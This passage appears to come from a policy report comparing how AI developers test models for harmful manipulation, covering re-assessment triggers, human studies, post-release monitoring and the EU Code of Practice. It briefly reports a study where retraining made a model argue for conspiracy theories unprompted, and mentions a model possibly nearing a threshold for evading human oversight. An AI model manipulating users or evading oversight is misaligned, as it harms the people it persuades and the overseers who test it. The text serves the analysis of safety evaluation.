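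- A later version gets another full assessment only if it is materially more capable, and if the increase could undermine the company's reasons for considering the risk acceptable.
- To check this, the company looks at general benchmarks and facts such as the model's size, and may run lighter versions of its safety tests.
- Evidence from live use can lead the company to revise its assessment.

The framework's weak point is that it uses general capability to decide when to test again. In *Emergent Persuasion*, retraining a small model on harmless persuasive arguments more than doubled how often it argued for conspiracy theories unprompted. A change like that needn't affect a model's scores on maths or coding. Running the lighter propensity test on every version would catch some of these cases, but the framework makes such tests optional.

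As releases speed up, it matters more how often the company repeats the human study. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) came out in October, and by the end of that month Help Net Security had reported on Argon's successor, Carbon. The Argon report includes a separate assessment of harmful manipulation, with independent external testing. In the summary that thezvi quotes, Google says it can't rule out that Argon would approach three levels without safeguards. These concern cyberattacks, biological weapons and evading human oversight, not manipulation.

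xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also includes harmful manipulation in its assessment of dangerous capabilities. By contrast, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*, OpenAI stopped assessing persuasion before release when it updated its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, in April 2025. OpenAI said it would monitor for manipulation after release.

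OpenAI's monitoring can show how often real conversations contain manipulation, including kinds that nobody thought to test for. It can't show how many people the manipulation changed unless the company adds a control group, and it starts only once the public is using the chatbot. Google DeepMind's human studies estimate the effect of a manipulation attempt, but not how many attempts users will encounter.

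Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to evaluating their most capable models for harmful manipulation before release and monitoring them afterwards, so they can't rely on monitoring alone. They can largely choose their own evaluations, and the code's examples include benchmarks, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), simulations, and studies with people. A company might therefore try to meet its evaluation commitment with a benchmark of persuasion attempts, without measuring any effect on people.
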